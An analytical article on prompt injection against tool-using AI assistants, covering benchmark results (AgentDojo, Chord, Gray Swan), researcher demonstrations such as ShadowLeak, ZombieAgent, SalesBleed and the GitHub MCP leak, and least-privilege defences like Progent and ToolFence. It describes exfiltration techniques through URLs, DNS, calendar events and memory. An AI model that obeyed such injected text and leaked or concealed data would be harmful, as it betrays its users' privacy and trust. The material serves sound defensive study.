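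Once the model calls the malicious tool, the attacker can take data or alter it. To take data, the attacker writes a tool description that requires more input than the service needs, such as the user's current location along with the address to be checked. To alter data, the attacker has the tool return a false value. One example tool was described as validating financial figures but returned the share price inflated by 10 per cent. The tools cannot read each other's results directly, so the attack depends on the model to pass data between them.

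Li and colleagues built a scanner called Chord to test this automatically. For each legitimate tool, GPT-4o wrote a malicious one, and a test assistant with access to both carried out tasks that required the legitimate tool. In separate tests of five rounds each, Chord tried to get the assistant to call the malicious tool just before the legitimate one or just after it. A legitimate tool counted as vulnerable if the attack worked in at least one round.

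The researchers started with 281 tools from LangChain and a similar framework, Llama-Index, and excluded those that required paid accounts or complicated set-ups, which left 66. The model called the malicious companion for 50 of them (about 75 per cent). The companion took data in 48 cases (72 per cent) and altered it in 45 (68 per cent). Based on the counts, the last two percentages are shares of all 66 tools, although the paper's introduction describes them as shares of the hijacked tools. Among the 50 hijacked tools, the rates were 96 and 90 per cent. The main obstacle was therefore getting the model to call the companion, after which the rest of the attack usually worked at least once.

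The one-in-five threshold makes these figures look somewhat worse than they would be in a typical session. For ten of the hijacked tools, Li and colleagues also report average rates over repeated attempts, with and without four existing defences.

| Defence | Companion called (before / after target) | Data taken (before / after target) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% / 73% | 49% / 46% |
| Removing unneeded data from arguments | 66% / 74% | 55% / 44% |
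| Filtering out unneeded tools | 67% / 57% | 51% / 61% |
| Marking tool results as data | 60% / 79% | 59% / 40% |
| Detecting injected instructions | 77% / 76% | 50% / 61% |

No defence reduced every figure, and some rates were higher with a defence than without one. Each hijacking rate is based on at most 50 attempts, so differences of around 10 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The tool filter blocked more malicious companions than any other defence, although it sometimes removed the legitimate tool as well.

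Two of the defences look for instructions in tool results, or tell the model to ignore them. They do not help much because the malicious tools return ordinary-looking data, such as a company abbreviation, and influence the model through their descriptions. Removing unneeded data does not help much either, because the request for extra data fits the task. For example, a model asked to find the nearest airport has an apparent reason to share the user's location.

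Later experiments support the part of the attack that depends on descriptions. *ToolTweak* (2025) rewrote tools' names and descriptions, and six models then selected almost all the altered tools more often. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) tested three models on four tasks. The models called a malicious tool with a crafted description in 59 per cent of cases on average, ranging from 38 to 78 per cent by model. The user's own task still succeeded in 81 per cent of cases, so users would often have no reason to look further. When the tool had a plausible name but no crafted description, the models still called it in 39 per cent of cases on average.

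All three experiments begin with the malicious tool already available to the model, so they cannot show how often developers install one or how many malicious tools the public repositories contain.

### What AgentDojo measures

AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich introduced in 2024, is a common benchmark for attacks through untrusted text. According to NIST, the US standards institute, it simulates an office workspace, a travel service, Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the model has a legitimate task and reads data containing instructions for a different one, such as sending money to the attacker. The version used in *SecOPD* (2026) has 949 pairs of user and attacker tasks, 560 of them in the workspace.

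In AgentDojo, the model calls simulated tools, and a program checks what has changed in the environment. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses the benchmark because this check separates working attacks from cases where a model merely claims to have acted. AgentDojo measures how often the model completes the user's task without an attack, how often it does so under attack, and how often it completes the attacker's task. A single run can count towards both of the last two measures, for example if the model pays the user's bill and then the attacker.

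Recent general-purpose models rarely fall for the benchmark's fixed attacks, even with no added defence. In *GRAD* (October 2026), DeepSeek Flash completed the attacker's task in one of 70 runs, although the hostile text reached it every time. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) ran 896 of its own cases on each model, using AgentDojo's tools. Ordinary injected instructions succeeded 13.4 per cent of the time against Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and at most 0.1 per cent of the time against every other model. Specialised models can be much more vulnerable. In *CT0* (2026), an unguarded cybersecurity model carried out the attacker's task in 16 of 64 runs.

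A score near zero can also result from inaction. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 never completed the attacker's task under the default instructions. The researchers found in the records that it often held back from financial actions when details were missing, so they told it to act without asking for clarification. An assistant that stops to ask is safer, but some of its low score comes from caution about incomplete requests rather than from recognising attacks.

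Newly generated attacks succeed more often than fixed ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates attacks for AgentDojo's environments, and against DeepSeek-v4-Pro they succeeded 8.2 per cent of the time overall and 13.2 per cent of the time in the banking environment. Both rates were higher than the fixed attack's success rate against the same model without a defence.

The user's request also affects how often attacks succeed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in the banking environment, *AutoDojo*'s attacks succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time when the user left the choice of action most open, and 13.9 per cent when the request was fully specified. By the same logic, a user who tells the office assistant to "deal with this email" gives the supplier's text more influence than one who asks it to attach the delivery schedule.

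Human attackers also keep finding weaknesses. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised. You'd never know* describes a three-week competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt succeeded only if the model took a harmful action and concealed it from the user, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers kept succeeding at a roughly constant rate until the end, so a longer competition would probably have produced more successes.

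These results are better evidence about p than about L. Each AgentDojo scenario gives the attacker one goal and records whether the model achieved it, so leaking one message and leaking a whole mailbox would both count as one success. Every attack run also contains hostile text by design, so the rate does not predict how often real sessions go wrong. The results also leave out damage that lasts beyond a session. Chu found no benchmark in the surveyed literature that tests attacks that persist across sessions, for instance through an assistant's stored memory.

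### Does adding tools make attacks more successful?

None of the experiments above tests the centralised pattern directly. A direct test would keep the model and the hostile text the same, add tools step by step, and record what the attacker obtained each time. Zhao and colleagues come closest to the opposite test, in which the tools stay fixed and the model changes.

*SEAL* (2026) varies the number of tools, but it measures whether an attack succeeds, not how much it can reach. An automated search tuned the attack on a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, with three tools available. The attack worked moderately well with four or five tools, was much weaker with eight and failed completely with 20. When the search included larger sets of tools, the success rate with 20 tools rose to about 67 per cent.

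So a larger set of tools can disrupt an attack prepared for a smaller set, but this is weak protection if the attacker can practise on a similar set, as anyone who can buy the same office assistant can. The result comes from one small model in one scenario, and it may not hold for larger models or for attacks written in ordinary language.

When hostile text arrives may matter more than the number of tools. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) placed the same kind of instruction in the result of one of the first five tool calls, with 20 trials for each position. GPT-4o-mini followed the instruction in 60 per cent of trials after the first call, 20 per cent after the second and 10 per cent after the third. The rate was zero after the fourth and fifth, but those positions lay outside the agent's normal sequence of calls, so in some trials the text may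 never have reached the model. If the pattern holds for other models, the office assistant would be most exposed when it starts a task by opening a stranger's email, and many of its tasks start that way.

The claim that a manipulated session can reach further when it has more tools therefore rests mainly on how access works, since a session cannot call a tool it does not have. No one has yet measured how much more data attackers would obtain in practice from an assistant with 12 tools than from one with three.

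## What has happened in deployed products?

Security researchers have attacked commercial assistants through the same connectors that customers use. Their reports describe what a manipulated session reached, and many also explain how the vendor fixed the problem. A vendor can limit what a session can reach, for instance by removing a tool or some of the data, or close the one channel through which the data left. All the cases below are demonstrations by researchers.

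### Two ChatGPT plugins in 2023

In May 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger had ChatGPT open a web page that contained hostile instructions. ChatGPT fetched the page with the WebPilot plugin, retrieved email from Gmail with a second plugin, Zapier, and then sent the data out by using WebPilot to open a web address that contained it. Willison, in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called this the first working demonstration he had seen of a ChatGPT plugin attack that leaked private data.

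Two plugins were enough because WebPilot could both bring text in and send data out. The office assistant has the same combination in `fetch_page` and `read_email`.

OpenAI's rules for plugins would have done little to prevent this. According to Iqbal and colleagues, OpenAI required plugins to ask for confirmation before requests that might alter the user's data, but reading an email and opening a web page don't alter any data. OpenAI also restricted each plugin to communicating with its own domain, but WebPilot ran on its own server and was designed to fetch pages from other sites.

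Rehberger's own account of the exploit, *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* (Embrace The Red), describes it as a confused deputy problem and reports a fix. OpenAI later replaced plugins with Actions, but Iqbal and colleagues describe the two as similar in structure.

### A public bug report and private code

GitHub is a website where programmers store code in projects called repositories. Anyone can post a bug report, called an issue, on a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration in which such an issue contained hostile instructions. The researchers set up an account with public and private repositories for the demonstration, then asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Anthropic's desktop application, to look at the open issues in a public one. The model read the hostile issue, opened the account's private repositories and copied information from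 them into a proposed change to the public repository, where anyone could see it. The leaked information included the names of private repositories, the account holder's plan to move to South America and a salary.

All the tools came from GitHub's official MCP server. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison wrote that this one server supplied all three parts of his lethal trifecta. Zhao and colleagues found few such servers in their census, but this one was popular, with about 14,000 stars on GitHub. Reviewing the server for malicious code would not have helped, because every tool worked as described.

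Invariant Labs therefore argues that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server. Claude's desktop application asked users to confirm each call by default, but the researchers observe that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* adds that checking every action becomes a burden when an assistant makes many calls.

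The researchers recommended limiting each session to one repository, so that a model that had read the public issues could not then open private code. This rule would also prevent legitimate work across two repositories. It covers only GitHub actions, so a session with an email tool could still send out the contents of the one repository it had opened. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, so it has a commercial interest in recommending them, but the rule would block the sequence of calls in its demonstration whether or not the model detected the attack.

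DevClass also reports a proposal to show the model only contributions from people who already have permission to change the code. This would keep out most instructions from strangers, but it would also hide bug reports from ordinary users, which are one of the main reasons for having public issues.

### ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and OpenAI's two repairs

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that spends five to 30 minutes reading sources before it writes a report. Users can let it read their Gmail as well as the web. *ShadowLeak*, by the security firm Radware, describes how the firm used a single email to steal data from a test mailbox. The email contained instructions hidden from human readers, for example as white text on a white background. When the user asked for research on the day's emails, the model read the hostile message and a genuine one about a new employee. It then sent the employee's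 name and address to Radware's server.

This attack also needed only two tools. Gmail supplied the hostile text and the private data, and the browsing tool sent the data out. The user saw no sign of this on the screen. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer's network monitoring could not detect it.

OpenAI's safeguards blocked Radware's first, blunt versions of the attack, and later versions worked only some of the time. The researchers studied the model's displayed reasoning, found which tool could open web addresses, and revised the email until the attack succeeded in every repeated test.

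OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025. ShadowLeak had relied on the model adding stolen data to a web address, so OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it received them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

Less than two months later, Radware reported a way around the fix. OpenAI had stopped the model from writing data into a URL, but in Radware's *ZombieAgent* the attacker supplies a set of ready-made URLs, each standing for one character, and the model spells out the data by opening the matching ones. The fix did make theft slower, because a name and address that ShadowLeak could send in one request now took one request per character.

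| | ShadowLeak | ZombieAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Email | Email or shared file |
| Private data demonstrated or described | Gmail; Radware expected other connectors to be vulnerable | Gmail and other connected services, chat history, stored memories |
| Way out | Data added to a web address | Choice among ready-made addresses |
| Effect on later chats | None shown | Hostile instructions stored in memory |
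| Reported to OpenAI | 18 June 2025 | 26 September 2025 |
| Fixed | Early August 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| Repair | ChatGPT may not alter addresses | ChatGPT may open only certain links from emails |

ZombieAgent also exploited ChatGPT's memory, which stores information about the user between chats. OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT from using memory in a chat after it had used a connector, so a hostile email could not plant lasting instructions. But ChatGPT could still use memory first and a connector afterward, and a shared file could write to memory without a connector. Radware used a file to store instructions in memory that told ChatGPT to return to the attacker's email at the start of later chats.

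Radware also described how the attack could spread. ChatGPT would collect addresses from the victim's inbox and send them to the attacker's server. The server would then email the same instructions to each address, so ChatGPT would not need a tool for sending email.

OpenAI's second repair is stricter than its first. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, ChatGPT now refuses to open a link from an email unless the link appears in a well-known public index or the user has provided it in the chat. An attacker can therefore no longer just email it a set of private web addresses to open. As described, the rule covers only links from emails, but ZombieAgent could also arrive in a shared file. After both repairs, ChatGPT could still read a mailbox and browse the web for the same task.

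Anthropic had a similar problem. Willison had admired the protection against exfiltration in Claude's tool for fetching web pages, but in 2026 Ayush Paul found a hole in it. A single tool was enough because it could both read hostile instructions and send data out, and Claude's memories of earlier conversations supplied the private data.

### A theft that stayed inside the calendar

In January 2026 the security firm Miggo disclosed an attack on Google's Gemini assistant. According to The Hacker News, the attacker put hostile text in the description of a calendar invitation. The text had no effect until the user asked Gemini an ordinary question about their schedule. Gemini then summarised the user's private meetings, wrote the summary into a new calendar event and gave the user a harmless answer. In many company calendars, the attacker could see the new event.

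The session needed to read and create events, and a scheduling assistant can hardly work without both abilities. The calendar's sharing settings made creating an event a way to send data out, even though it looks like a change to the user's own records. The security firm Praetorian says more generally in the same report that any field, log, database entry or file a model can write to may become a way for data to leave.

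An earlier attack also used calendar invitations and reached further. According to Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack*, researchers took data from emails and controlled smart home devices. Google said it had fixed that flaw, but Gemini could still follow instructions in an invitation when Miggo tested it. Google has since fixed Miggo's attack too. The Hacker News does not report what Google changed, so it is unclear whether Gemini lost any access.

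### Salesforce and the sales enquiry form

Salesforce's software stores companies' customer and sales records, and its Agentforce product is for building AI agents that work with those records. Many companies put a Salesforce form on their websites, and enquiries from potential customers go straight from the form into the records. In September 2026 Zenity Labs disclosed SalesBleed, an attack that entered through this form. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that an attacker could submit hostile instructions without an account. The instructions took effect when an Agentforce agent later processed the enquiry as part of its normal work.

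Zenity's demonstration extracted company names and deal sizes. The same instructions could have asked for any data available to the agent's Query Records tool, typically including customer accounts and contacts. One tool therefore gave access to much of a company's sales data. The number of tools doesn't show how much data is exposed, because that depends on how many records the tool can query.

The agent could send data out without a separate messaging tool because it could display links and images to employees, which can cause an employee's browser to contact an outside server. Salesforce had a filter to remove links to untrusted addresses, but Zenity got past it using the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that browsers consult to find a website. A DNS lookup can carry data to whoever controls the website's domain name, even if the browser never loads the site. Removing `send_email`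 and `post_message` from the office assistant would leave a similar way for data to get out if the application displayed links or images from the model's answers.

Salesforce had added the filter after an earlier attack, ForcedLeak, which also entered Agentforce through a web form. The Hacker News (2025) reported in September 2025 that Salesforce responded to that attack by restricting links to a list of trusted addresses. Capsule Security then found another route from public forms to company data, in both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports that both companies patched it.

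Zenity reported SalesBleed in June 2026, and Salesforce finished repairing the filter on 18 August, which stopped the demonstrated attack. Poireault does not mention any reduction in the records that Query Records can reach, so the repair appears to have left the agent's authority unchanged.

### Two attacks from July 2026

Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes four attacks on AI agents that different research teams published within about ten days in July 2026. One involved Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude work in the user's browser. The extension has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. Manifold Security found that the extension did not check whether a click came from the user, so another extension could fake a click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar.

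In this case, Claude received what looked like a request from its user, and the mistake was in the software that accepted the click. The attacker did not need to deceive the model with hostile text, so better resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented the attack. Manifold rated the flaw high severity in the default setting and critical in "Act without asking" mode, in which Claude would read the data without requesting approval.

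Zenity Labs disclosed the AgentForger flaw in the same month. According to The Hacker News' *ChatGPT AgentForger Flaw Could Deploy Rogue Workspace Agents via a Phishing Link* (2026), it affected OpenAI's Agent Builder, a tool that let employees create their own ChatGPT agents. A link to the Builder could include an instruction, which the Builder carried out as soon as the page opened. This is a form of cross-site request forgery, an old kind of web attack in which a link makes the victim's logged-in browser send a request they didn't intend. An employee who clicked such a link could unknowingly create an agent for the attacker.

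The attacker instructed the Builder to attach every connector the employee had already authorised, turn off approval for all of them and run the new agent every hour. The agent then followed instructions in the attacker's emails and replied with the results. An employee might have authorised email, files and team chat at different times for different reasons, but the attacker could combine them in one agent.

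AgentForger also showed that a confirmation prompt is a separate safeguard only if a manipulated session cannot switch it off. Agent Builder could change the approval setting on the attacker's instruction, so it controlled both the agent's tools and the check on their use. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by 8 June 2026, before it was disclosed, and plans to retire Agent Builder on 30 November.

### Why vendors tend to close the channel

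After ShadowLeak, ZombieAgent and SalesBleed, the known repairs restricted the web addresses that the product could open or display. This approach is reasonable because a session with no way to send data out cannot leak it, however much the session can read. It also leaves the product useful, whereas an email assistant without access to email would have little purpose.

Finding every channel through which data can leave is difficult. OpenAI's first repair stopped leaks through altered addresses but not through a choice between addresses, and Salesforce's filter did not stop data from leaving through DNS. Data can also leave in a calendar entry or a public code change. Each repair blocked one technique but left the session with access to the same private data, which another technique could leak. Limiting what a session can access does not require anticipating the technique, because a session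 that cannot open the private repositories cannot leak them through any channel.

Stopping an application from sending data to an attacker does not prevent damage inside the user's account. Radware got ChatGPT to alter a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. The attack did not require sending the attacker any data.

OpenAI took a different kind of measure when it separated memory from connectors, limiting which tools one chat could combine. The rule blocked the direct route from a hostile email into memory, but it failed because it applied only when the tools were used in one order. That gap does not show that such separation is useless.

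Vendors have meanwhile been giving their models more access. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that ChatGPT's connectors moved from a trial version to general availability in December 2025, the same month OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent. Some vendors now offer restricted modes, but customers still make many of the decisions about what to connect.

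### What case reports leave out

A working demonstration proves that an attack was possible in a particular product, but not how often such attacks happen. Case reports do not give the number of sessions in which an attack could have occurred or the number of attempts that failed. Radware puts ChatGPT's users at more than 800 million a week, and two flaws in a product used that widely are almost no evidence about the risk in an average session.

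The success rates in these reports need similar care. Radware's 100 per cent success rate for ShadowLeak applies to the final version of an email that the researchers refined after several failures. They also prepared the mailbox and chose the user's request. Radware does not give the number of tests, and even ten successes in ten tests would be compatible with a true rate as low as about 74 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

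Most of the reports come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Their commercial interest is more likely to affect which attacks they publish and how severe they make them sound than to make them report flaws that don't exist. Bugcrowd, which Radware used to report ZombieAgent, reproduced the attack before forwarding the report to OpenAI, and vendors' fixes are further evidence that the flaws were real. Researchers also usually wait for a fix before publishing, as Zenity did with SalesBleed, so unfixed flaws are probably under-represented.

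Incident records can blur the difference between a demonstration and a theft. According to OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, data theft occurred before OpenAI's fix, but Radware's own report describes only demonstrations. The monitor's entry on Capsule Security's findings also classifies the flaws as exploited in practice, although its summary describes a discovery by researchers. Counting such entries as crimes would overstate the number of known thefts. The phrase "in the wild" often refers to attacks by criminals, but Rehberger and Invariant Labs use it to mean only that a flaw exists in a live product.

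The lack of a confirmed theft in these cases is also weak evidence that none took place. In ShadowLeak, the data left from OpenAI's servers and the user saw nothing unusual, and in the Gemini attack the user received a normal answer, so victims of a real attack might have had no reason to report it. The vendors could provide better evidence by searching their logs for past attacks and publishing what they found, including how many sessions they examined.

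## Can an application withhold the tools a task does not need?

The known fixes to ChatGPT and Agentforce blocked particular routes for data to leave, but sessions kept much the same tools. An application can instead withhold the tools that the current task does not need, which applies least privilege directly. The model is as easy to deceive as before, so p in p × L hardly changes, but a manipulated session has fewer tools to misuse.

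Developers can limit tool access once for the whole application, separately for each task or step, or by restricting the values allowed in a single call. A finer limit lets an attacker do less, but it takes more effort to write and is more likely to block something the user wanted.

### One list for each application or role

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a list of the ten main security risks in applications built on language models. An early entry on plugins, *LLM07*, notes that the model calls them and the application cannot control their execution. It advises developers to expose as little functionality as possible.

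OWASP now calls the broader problem excessive agency, meaning that an application can do damage when its model produces unexpected or manipulated output, whatever the cause. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives three root causes:

- **Excessive functionality:** the tools do more than the application needs. A developer who wants a tool for reading documents might install one that also deletes them.
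- **Excessive permissions:** the tool's account can do too much. A tool meant to read a database might log in with the right to change it.
- **Excessive autonomy:** nobody checks a high-impact action before it happens.

One of the entry's examples is close to the office assistant. A personal assistant summarises incoming mail, but the plugin its developer chose can also send messages. A hostile email gets the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. OWASP suggests a plugin that can only read mail, a login that permits only reading, or a requirement that the user review every draft and press "send". With the read-only login, the mail service will reject the call even if a developer includes a sending tool by mistake.

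OWASP (2026) moved excessive agency from sixth place to third in the August edition of its ranking of LLM risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The rise reflects practitioners' growing concern and does not measure losses.

Some products already let customers set such lists. In Claude, administrators can add or delete whole connectors and set permissions for individual tools, as the security firm PromptArmor explains in *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications*.

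A company could use settings like these to give the office assistant's payroll tool only to payroll staff. Everyone else's assistant would then have 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 exfiltration chains instead of 30. Also removing the customer database for staff who never deal with customers would leave 18. These reductions are modest because a fixed list has to include every tool that someone in the role will need. A salesperson's assistant could still use email, files and customer records while summarising a newsletter. Fixed lists work best for narrow products, such as a mail summariser that needs only one tool.

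### A list for each task

The task "Summarise this email" needs only `read_email`, so the application can withhold the other 11 tools. This removes all 30 chains, because the session has no tool for sending data out. If the email contains an instruction to send the payroll to a stranger, the model may try to follow it, but it has no payroll tool and no way to send a message. The attacker can still distort the summary. Data could also escape if the application displayed links or images from the model's answer, as Agentforce did.

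The request "Reply to this email with a figure from this file" needs the same three tools as the reply to the supplier. Withholding every other tool still leaves one chain of tool calls that an attacker can use to send any file the user can open to any address.

The tools for a task have to be chosen before the model reads untrusted text. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a filter in which the model itself makes this choice. The model sees the user's request and the available tools and picks the ones the task is likely to require, and the application removes the rest. Because the model chooses before any tool has returned outside text, an instruction hidden in an email arrives too late to influence the choice.

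With GPT-4o, this simple filter reduced the attack success rate to below 8 per cent. The filter works when the attacker needs a tool that the user does not. In one of the benchmark's office tasks, the user asks how many appointments they have today, while an attacker wants the model to email out a security code. A model with only a calendar tool cannot send that email.

The filter cannot help when the user's task and the attacker's task need the same tools. In the banking environment, for example, a user asks the assistant to pay a bill, and an attacker asks it to send as much money as possible to another account. Both tasks need the payment tool, so the filter cannot withhold it. In about 17 per cent of the test cases, the tools for the user's task were also sufficient for the attacker's. Even with a perfect filter, the outcome in these cases depends on whether the model resists the attack.

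That share depends on how the researchers built the benchmark. They paired every user task with every attacker task in the same environment, so many attacks had little to do with what the user wanted. A real attacker who knew about the filter would choose a goal that fits the victim's usual requests. People often ask an email assistant to send email, so the share of useful attacks that survive filtering could be much higher than 17 per cent.

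A list fixed at the start also fails when nobody can know which tools the task will need. If the user says "do what Alice asks in her email", the application has to read the email to find out. A filter applied before then would have to either keep most of the 12 tools or leave the task unfinished.

### A list that changes at each step

Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose recalculating the list of tools shown to the model before every call. Their method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, includes a dangerous tool only when the current step of the task needs it and a trusted source has authorised its use.

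The developer first writes a contract for each tool. It records the facts the tool requires, the facts it produces, a risk level, and any authorisations it needs. Reading and searching count as low risk, reversible changes to the user's data as medium, and sending, deleting, sharing or paying as high. The application keeps a set of established facts, called the state. If R is the set of facts a tool requires, α its set of authorisations and s the current state, a medium- or high-risk tool is admissible only if

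R ⊆ s and α ⊆ s.

In words, the state must already contain everything the tool requires and every authorisation. Low-risk tools need only the first condition.

Before each call, the application searches for the route from the current state to the user's goal with the lowest score. A route's score is its number of steps plus λ times the total risk of its tools, where low-, medium- and high-risk tools count as 0, 1 and 4. The setting λ determines how strongly the application avoids risk. At the default λ of 2, the risk of a single high-risk tool adds 8 to the score, so the application will accept a considerably longer route to avoid it.

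The application then shows the model only the authorised tools for the next step of that route. If there are none, it offers a tool that can obtain the missing authorisation, such as one that prompts the user to confirm a recipient. If no such tool exists, the application stops and requests outside help.

In one example, a user asks the assistant to reply to Dana's email about a budget. The route is to search the mailbox, read the message, draft a reply and send it. `send_email` requires an authorisation called `recipient_confirmed`, so the application withholds that tool while the model searches for and reads the message. If the user had asked only for a summary, the application would never make `send_email` available to the model.

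#### Authorisation must come from a trusted source

Iyer and Suresh Babu divide facts into trusted and untrusted, and require every authorisation to be a trusted fact, because this protection would be worthless if an email could confirm its own recipient. A trusted fact can come only from a user's confirmation, a verification tool or a check by the system, not from a tool that copies or summarises outside text.

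The method was tested on about 100 simulated tools and 182 tasks. In 80 of the tasks, a dangerous tool looked useful before the assistant had authority to use it. Adding hostile instructions to these 80 tasks in three wordings produced 240 attacks. The first test replaced the language model with a simple program that obeyed every injected instruction if it could see the necessary tool.

| Tools shown at each step | Average number of medium- and high-risk tools visible | Successful attacks |
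|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26.00 | 100% |
| Ten closest keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% |
| Tools whose required facts are present | 1.51 | 75% |
| Next step on the shortest route | 0.20 | 25% |
| Risk-Aware Causal Gating | 0.18 | 0% |

Keyword matching hid about 90 per cent of the risky tools but stopped no attacks, because the tool the attacker wanted was always among those left. The number of tools on a list is therefore a poor guide to its safety. The result suggests that tool search, which selects tools by relevance, offers little protection if the model obeys the attacker.

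All five methods completed every legitimate task, but when the researchers lowered λ to 0.5, the success rate of their own method fell to 89 per cent. The application kept choosing short routes through dangerous tools and then blocking them for lack of authorisation. Setting λ too low therefore makes the assistant less useful, although no attack succeeded at any setting tested.

The researchers then replaced the obedient program with seven language models, including Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Amazon's Nova Pro. Every model made the attacker's call in 25 per cent of trials with the shortest-route filter and in none with Risk-Aware Causal Gating. All seven completed every task that legitimately needed a dangerous tool. The added checks raised average token use by about 17 per cent, from 2,101 to 2,456 tokens per task.

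The seven results are identical because every model called the dangerous tool whenever the shortest-route filter showed it too early, which happened in 20 of the 80 tasks (25 per cent). Models normally differ a good deal in how well they resist injection. They probably behaved alike here because the test software forced them to select a tool where it could, and the filter often left very few to choose from. The experiment confirms that a model cannot call a withheld tool, but it provides little information about the models.

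In a further test, the hostile text could write the required authorisation into the state, and the attack success rate returned to 25 per cent, the same as without the authorisation check. The check's added protection therefore depends entirely on preventing attackers from creating trusted facts.

Iyer and Suresh Babu wrote the tools, tasks and attacks themselves, and they acknowledge that they have not tested the method on an independent benchmark such as AgentDojo. Their simulation also leaves out the ambiguous results and unexpected errors that real services produce.

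The method would do little to protect the reply to the supplier, because the task and the attack need the same three tools in the same order. `read_file` counts as low risk because it changes nothing, even if the file is confidential. In the researchers' set-up, `read_email` can supply `recipient_confirmed` from verified information about the message. Here that information would correctly identify the supplier, who is also the attacker. Once the application has shown the model a tool, the method does not check which file or address the model enters.

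### Rules on the values in a call

An attacker who cannot add a tool can try to change a tool's arguments, such as the recipient of an email, as in the DTap tests. Preventing this requires rules about arguments as well as tool names.

#### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) places a checking program between the model and its tools. The program compares each call with a list of rules. A rule might allow `send_slack_msg` only when the recipient is Alice, or `read_emails` only for the 20 most recent messages. The program blocks any call that matches no rule and returns an error, so the model can continue with the rest of the task.

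In Progent, a language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as new information arrives. This is more flexible than a list fixed at the start, but hostile text could influence the rules. Progent therefore uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all be true at once, to check whether each proposed change would permit any call that the old rules blocked. If it would, the change needs explicit approval. Otherwise, it takes effect automatically.

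Suppose Alice asks the assistant to carry out a to-do list she emailed to herself. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The tasks are to summarise her recent emails and post the summary to her Slack account, so the model proposes adding tools for these steps, and Progent requests approval. Once the assistant looks up her Slack name, the rules narrow to that one recipient without approval. One of the recent emails then contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this deceives the model that writes the rules, the solver identifies `send_email` as a new permission, and the approver can refuse it.

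Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB, another benchmark for attacks on agents. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful as before, and that only 6 per cent of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval.

Infrequent prompts make careless approval less likely, but the approver still faces a difficult decision, because Alice's to-do list and the attacker's instruction both arrive by email and both lead to a request for more tools. Operators can also set Progent to approve every expansion automatically. Progent would then prevent very little, because its guarantee covers only unapproved changes.

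*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises three related objections. Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete rules, and people make mistakes when they write them by hand. Hostile tool results may also lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. Finally, Progent checks only tool calls, so it does not stop attacks on the text of the model's answer. The approval step prevents unnoticed loosening if the approver is careful, but the other two objections remain.

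#### ToolFence and MiniScope

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) focuses on attacks that use the expected tool with the wrong value. In its example, a user asks the assistant to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, but a hostile message from another source tells the model to pay the same amount to a different account. A rule that only restricts which tools the model can call, or only limits the amount, would allow this payment.

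ToolFence checks where the value came from. Before the assistant reads any outside text, a separate model call turns the user's request into a set of permissions. Each permission specifies a tool, its effect, the permitted sources of its arguments, the stage of the task and a budget. Tool results can supply values but cannot create permissions. Ordinary code then checks every call against the permissions. In the payment example, the request creates one permission for a single payment to the recipient in the bill, so the code refuses to pay another account or to make the same payment twice.

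Sometimes a legitimate task needs a step that the permissions do not cover, such as searching a cloud drive for the file the user named. ToolFence sends such cases to an isolated language model, which can add a permission if it judges that the user's request requires one. This saves the user from approving each addition, but a model again decides whether to widen access, based on a proposal from an assistant that may already be following an attacker's instructions.

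With the model Qwen3-max on AgentDojo, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2 per cent to zero. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell by 2 percentage points. The overhead was 1.63× in the timed runs. The researchers also tested three other models and three other benchmarks, including one for malicious tools. ToolFence had the lowest or joint-lowest attack success rate in 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

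A value's source does not prove that the value is correct. If the attacker wrote the bill, the account number still comes from the source the user specified, so the payment goes through, just as it does when a person falls for ordinary invoice fraud.

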